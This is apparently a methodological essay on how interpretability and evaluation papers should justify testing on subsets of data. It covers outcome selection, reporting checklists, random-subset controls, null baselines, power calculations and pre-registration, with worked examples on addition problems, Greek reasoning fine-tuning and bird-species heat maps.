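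Interpretability researchers often select on outcomes by studying only the prompts that a model answers correctly. For example, a model might solve 600 of 1,000 addition problems. A research team keeps those 600, switches off a few attention heads, and sees accuracy fall from 100% to 90%, so the heads seem to help the model add. But if switching them off also corrects 60 of the 400 wrong answers, accuracy on all 1,000 problems is still 60%. The team couldn't have seen this because it kept no wrong answers that could be corrected. It would also need a null baseline, such as switching off randomly chosen heads.

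Correct answers can also be lucky guesses. If a model knows the answer to 40% of four-option questions and guesses the rest, it will get 55% right, and about 27% of those correct answers will be guesses. A mechanism the team finds on the correct answers may not produce all of them.

The restriction is justified when the claim is about how a model produces correct answers, since a failed attempt may not involve the process under study. It makes little difference when failures are rare, as in the GPT-2 circuit, where the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of sentences. In the addition example, if disrupting the heads does more damage than disrupting random ones, the team could write: "On the 60% of problems that the model solved, these heads contributed to the correct answer." The team shouldn't write that the heads are how the model does addition, because that claim also covers the problems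 the model got wrong.

The restricted set also does not support the claim that the heads explain why the model solves some problems and fails on others. The team would have to compare the 600 correct answers with the 400 wrong ones to test that claim. If the heads behave the same way in both groups, something else must account for the difference.

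## What a paper should state to justify its experiments and data

Readers can check a claim against its evidence only if the paper states which items the researchers tested, how they chose them, and what larger group the claim is about. Several published standards specify what authors should report, but few deal directly with subsets.

### What the standards ask for

The NeurIPS conference rejects any paper that arrives without a completed checklist. In the NeurIPS (2026) version, authors answer 16 questions with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and justify each answer in a sentence or two. Four of the questions bear on the choice of test data:

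- **Claims.** The abstract and introduction should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings".
- **Limitations.** Authors should discuss the scope of their claims, for example if they tested only a few datasets or did only a few runs.
- **Experimental details.** Authors should describe their data splits and how they chose them.
- **Statistical significance.** Authors should report error bars or significance tests, and say which source of variation the error bars capture.

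None of the four questions is directly about whether the authors tested only part of a benchmark. A team that tested its explanation method on 100 hand-picked photographs out of 50,000 could calculate error bars over those 100 and truthfully answer "Yes" to the last question. The checklist of ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences on language processing, is similar, but it also mentions papers that cover only a few languages.

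The REFORMS checklist by Kapoor and colleagues (2024) has 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning in their research. Authors who complete it state which population their claim is about, how they sampled it, why the data represent it, and where they would not expect the findings to hold. Interpretability researchers could answer the same questions about the photographs, neurons or prompts they test.

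Moshkovitz and colleagues wrote a checklist for explainability papers. Its five points are a precise definition of the goal, claims that an experiment could refute, a faithfulness test that fits the goal, a concrete application, and an evaluation with users in the intended setting. They count it as a failure when a paper offers a picture as validation or claims a vague benefit such as "helps trust". But none of the five points covers how to choose the test items, so a team could satisfy them all with ten photographs it picked because they looked good. To prevent such cherry-picking in research on model internals, Lan and colleagues recommend testing on a random subset of the data or on all of it.

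*Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the most specific official advice on dividing a benchmark. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union, and its guide covers automated tests of what language models can do. The guide recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the reported result. The percentages are a rule of thumb, but the guide recommends documenting the split and the reasons for it. It lists tuning on the same items that produce the final result as one of the most common and consequential mistakes.

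Explanation methods have settings, such as how many noisy copies of an image to average. Researchers who choose those settings using the same images they report results on will overstate how well the method works.

In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the American standards agency NIST announced similar draft guidance, a set of voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running evaluations and reporting results. In a separate report, NIST analysed the scores of 22 language models on three benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, to estimate "generalized accuracy", a model's accuracy on the wider range of questions that a benchmark represents. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain than accuracy on the benchmark itself because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that range.

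Many benchmark papers fall short of these standards. Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks with a team of 29 experts. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 27% used convenience samples, meaning items that were easy to obtain, such as questions from existing exams. An exam that bans calculators, for example, uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model that does well on it may still fail with larger numbers.

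### Whether checklists change papers

There is little direct evidence that checklists help. NeurIPS has had one since 2021, but the 16% figure covers several conferences and has no comparison group without a checklist, so it doesn't show whether the checklist helped.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS trial in which a language model commented on authors' checklist answers. Authors volunteered 234 papers, and about 70% of survey respondents said they would revise their papers or their answers. This is some evidence that feedback on a checklist helps, but the participants were volunteers and the survey mostly measured what they intended to do.

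*Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025) cites a hypothesis that researchers in fields with established standards follow good practice more often but report it less, because everyone takes it for granted. If so, a paper that gives no selection rule may still have used a good one, but readers can't tell whether it did.

### A random subset as a control

Researchers who select data carefully can test whether the selection mattered by comparing the selected data with a random subset of the same size. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) ran this control on training data in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*.

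Researchers fine-tuning open language models to reason in Greek scored 62,562 worked solutions for signs of actual reasoning, such as noticing a flaw and correcting it. They then trained one model on the 15,607 highest-scoring solutions and another, with the same recipe, on 15,607 drawn at random. They had pre-registered a prediction that the model trained on the selected solutions would score more than 2 points higher.

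| Training data | Average structure score | Result on the Greek benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All 62,562 solutions | not given | 69.5 |
| 15,607 with the highest scores | 0.836 | 69.5 |
| 15,607 drawn at random | 0.587 | 69.0 |

The last row shows that a random quarter of the data did almost as well as the selected quarter. Without that row, Kirouane and Petrocheilos could have reported that a well-chosen quarter did as well as all the data, and readers would have credited the selection. The control also led them to name the selected set "Subset", because the evidence did not support naming it after the selection method.

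But the result doesn't show that selection is useless, even though they conclude that it "does nothing". When they trained a related configuration three times and changed only the random seed, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They give a formula for the number of training runs that each condition needs for a 90% chance of detecting a difference Δ when scores have a standard deviation of σ:

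n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

With σ at 4.4 and Δ at 2, this comes to about 102 runs per condition. Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, but even at the bottom of its 95% interval, 2.3 points, each condition would need 28 runs. The experiment could therefore have missed a real 2-point benefit, so its failure to support the prediction does not refute it.

The same control works for explanation methods. If researchers have a reason to test particular images, they can also test an equal number drawn at random from the rest and report both results.

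### A justification for ten bird species

Suppose a team has built a heat-map method that it must fit separately to each class. The classifier recognises 200 bird species, and the test set has 30 photographs of each. Fitting the method takes eight hours per species on a graphics processor, or 1,600 hours for all 200, so the team tests the method on ten species.

An explanation passes if blurring the region it highlights lowers the classifier's score more than blurring a random region of the same size and shape. The paper could justify its data like this:

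> Our claim concerns 184 of the classifier's 200 species. Before testing, we excluded the ten species on which we had developed the method, and six whose test photographs also appear in the training data. We drew ten of the 184 at random, and registered the list, the test and the analysis before fitting the method to any of them. We did not test all 184 because fitting takes eight hours per species. For the null baseline, we fitted the method to a copy of the classifier with random weights, and tested the resulting maps on the trained classifier. On the development species, the method's advantage over this baseline had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so ten species gave us an 80% chance of detecting an average advantage of 15 points. The method's explanations passed on 74% of the photographs and the baseline's on 58%, an average advantage of 16 points (95% interval: 7 to 25).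 On the ten development species, which we had picked by hand, the advantage was 27 points. On ten dog breeds drawn at random from a second dataset, it was 6 points (−3 to 15). We conclude that, averaged over these 184 bird species, the method finds regions that matter to this classifier better than the null baseline does, but we have not shown this for dogs.

The null baseline matters here because the obvious comparison, 50%, is too low. Birds tend to be near the centre of a photograph, so even a map from a random network often highlights the bird and beats a randomly placed region.

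The interval is wide because photographs of one species tend to pass or fail together, so the calculation counts ten species rather than 300 photographs. If the species' pass rates have a standard deviation of 14 points, the margin of error on the 74% is 2.26 × 14/√10, or about 10 points (2.26 replaces the usual 1.96 because the sample is small). Treating the photographs as 300 independent results would give a margin of 5 points. The team should also list the result for each species, a kind of breakdown that Olteanu and colleagues recommend.

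Testing only ten species is reasonable because the method takes additional work for each species. If each photograph took the same work regardless of species, the team should draw its 300 photographs from all 184 species instead, because that sample would represent the population much better with no extra work.

A weak version of the same paper might read:

> Following prior work, we evaluate our method on ten bird species. The explanations passed on 85% of the photographs, which shows that the method explains the classifier convincingly.

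The weak version could describe the same method and the same experiment. Its 85% comes from the development species, where the null baseline scored 58%. Its statements are all true, except possibly the conclusion, but it leaves out the baseline, the dogs, and the fact that the team picked the species by hand and tuned the method on them.

"Following prior work" can be a good reason if the authors want to compare their results with earlier ones on the same items. They should then name the earlier paper, explain how its authors chose the species, and add ten species drawn at random. If the earlier paper gave no reason for its choice, citing it doesn't justify making the same choice.

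### Fixing the choice in advance

Pre-registration means recording the predictions, data and analysis before seeing any results. The International Network considers it best practice for AI evaluations. Researchers who test on a subset of the data should register the population, exclusions, selection rule, number of items and score.

In the bird example, the average pass rate would vary between random draws of ten species with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. A team that tested five draws and published only the best would raise its reported pass rate by about 5 points on average, and could still truthfully say it had drawn the species at random.

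A dated registration prevents redrawing only if the team hasn't already run the tests, which is hard to prove when the photographs are public. The team could make redrawing harder by registering a rule that takes the random seed from a future public event, such as next week's lottery draw.

### Cost and box-ticking

Drawing ten species at random takes no more work than picking them by hand, so the objection that good controls take too many resources doesn't apply to it. NeurIPS does accept that objection as a reason for leaving out error bars, and the International Network treats it as an open question whether versions of an evaluation that use fewer resources count as good practice.

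A null baseline can take a long time to run, and in the bird example it doubles the fitting time. But if the team had time for only ten fits, it would learn more from five species with the baseline than from ten without it. If the method's advantage over the baseline has a standard deviation of 12 points between species, the average advantage across five species would have a margin of error of about 15 points. That is imprecise, but a score of 74% alone would be less useful, because readers wouldn't know that the method scores 58% when there is nothing to find.

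Controls can also save work if researchers run them early. Kirouane and Petrocheilos report that they spent several weeks building new training datasets to fix a problem that was mostly noise. They then checked the effect of the random seed, which took one extra training run and invalidated five conclusions they had written down. They advise running this control before any other comparison.

Another objection is that authors will fill in checklists mechanically. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, and they want guidelines to set minimum requirements that the community can revise. Olteanu and colleagues criticise papers that report every available metric without explaining why any of them is appropriate. A "Yes" to the question about error bars may also mean little, because the error bars might cover only repeated runs on the same ten photographs.

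Statements with specific facts are harder to write without thinking. A reviewer can check "We drew ten of 184 species at random, after these exclusions" against the code, and the statement is clearly false if the team picked the species by hand. The justification should appear next to the main result, where readers will see it. NeurIPS tells authors not to put experiments that are critical to their main claims in an appendix, and a null baseline is usually such an experiment.

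NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, which may reassure authors who fear that admitting to a small or unusual sample will get their paper rejected. Its guidelines for papers on evaluations and datasets add that a "no" on the checklist is typically not grounds for rejection. Reviewers may not always follow these instructions.

### The exception for exploratory work

Researchers often look through hundreds of examples to see what a method might reveal, before they have any prediction to register. Olteanu and colleagues describe pre-registration as a requirement for confirmatory research, which tests hypotheses, but not for exploratory research, which generates them. Lan and colleagues also think it is good for a new field to begin with free exploration, but they believe researchers studying model internals now have enough experience to start setting standards.

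An exploratory paper can show four striking heat maps without a random sample or a null baseline. It should label the maps as exploratory, and state how many the researchers looked at and why they chose these four. It shouldn't say how often the method works. If the maps suggest a hypothesis, for example that the classifier identifies gulls by their beaks, the researchers need new photographs to test it, because they already know the first four fit it.

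A new idea alone doesn't qualify a paper for this exception. The NeurIPS reviewing guidelines have a category called "Concept & Feasibility" for highly original ideas that are too large for one paper to validate. Papers in this category must still support their claims strongly, and under the guidelines, partly supported ideas belong in workshops.

NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but a paper in it must explain the failure and overturn a widely held belief. A heat-map method that works on bird images but shows no clear advantage on dog images would probably not qualify. The paper on the bird results may be the only place to publish the dog results, so it should include them.
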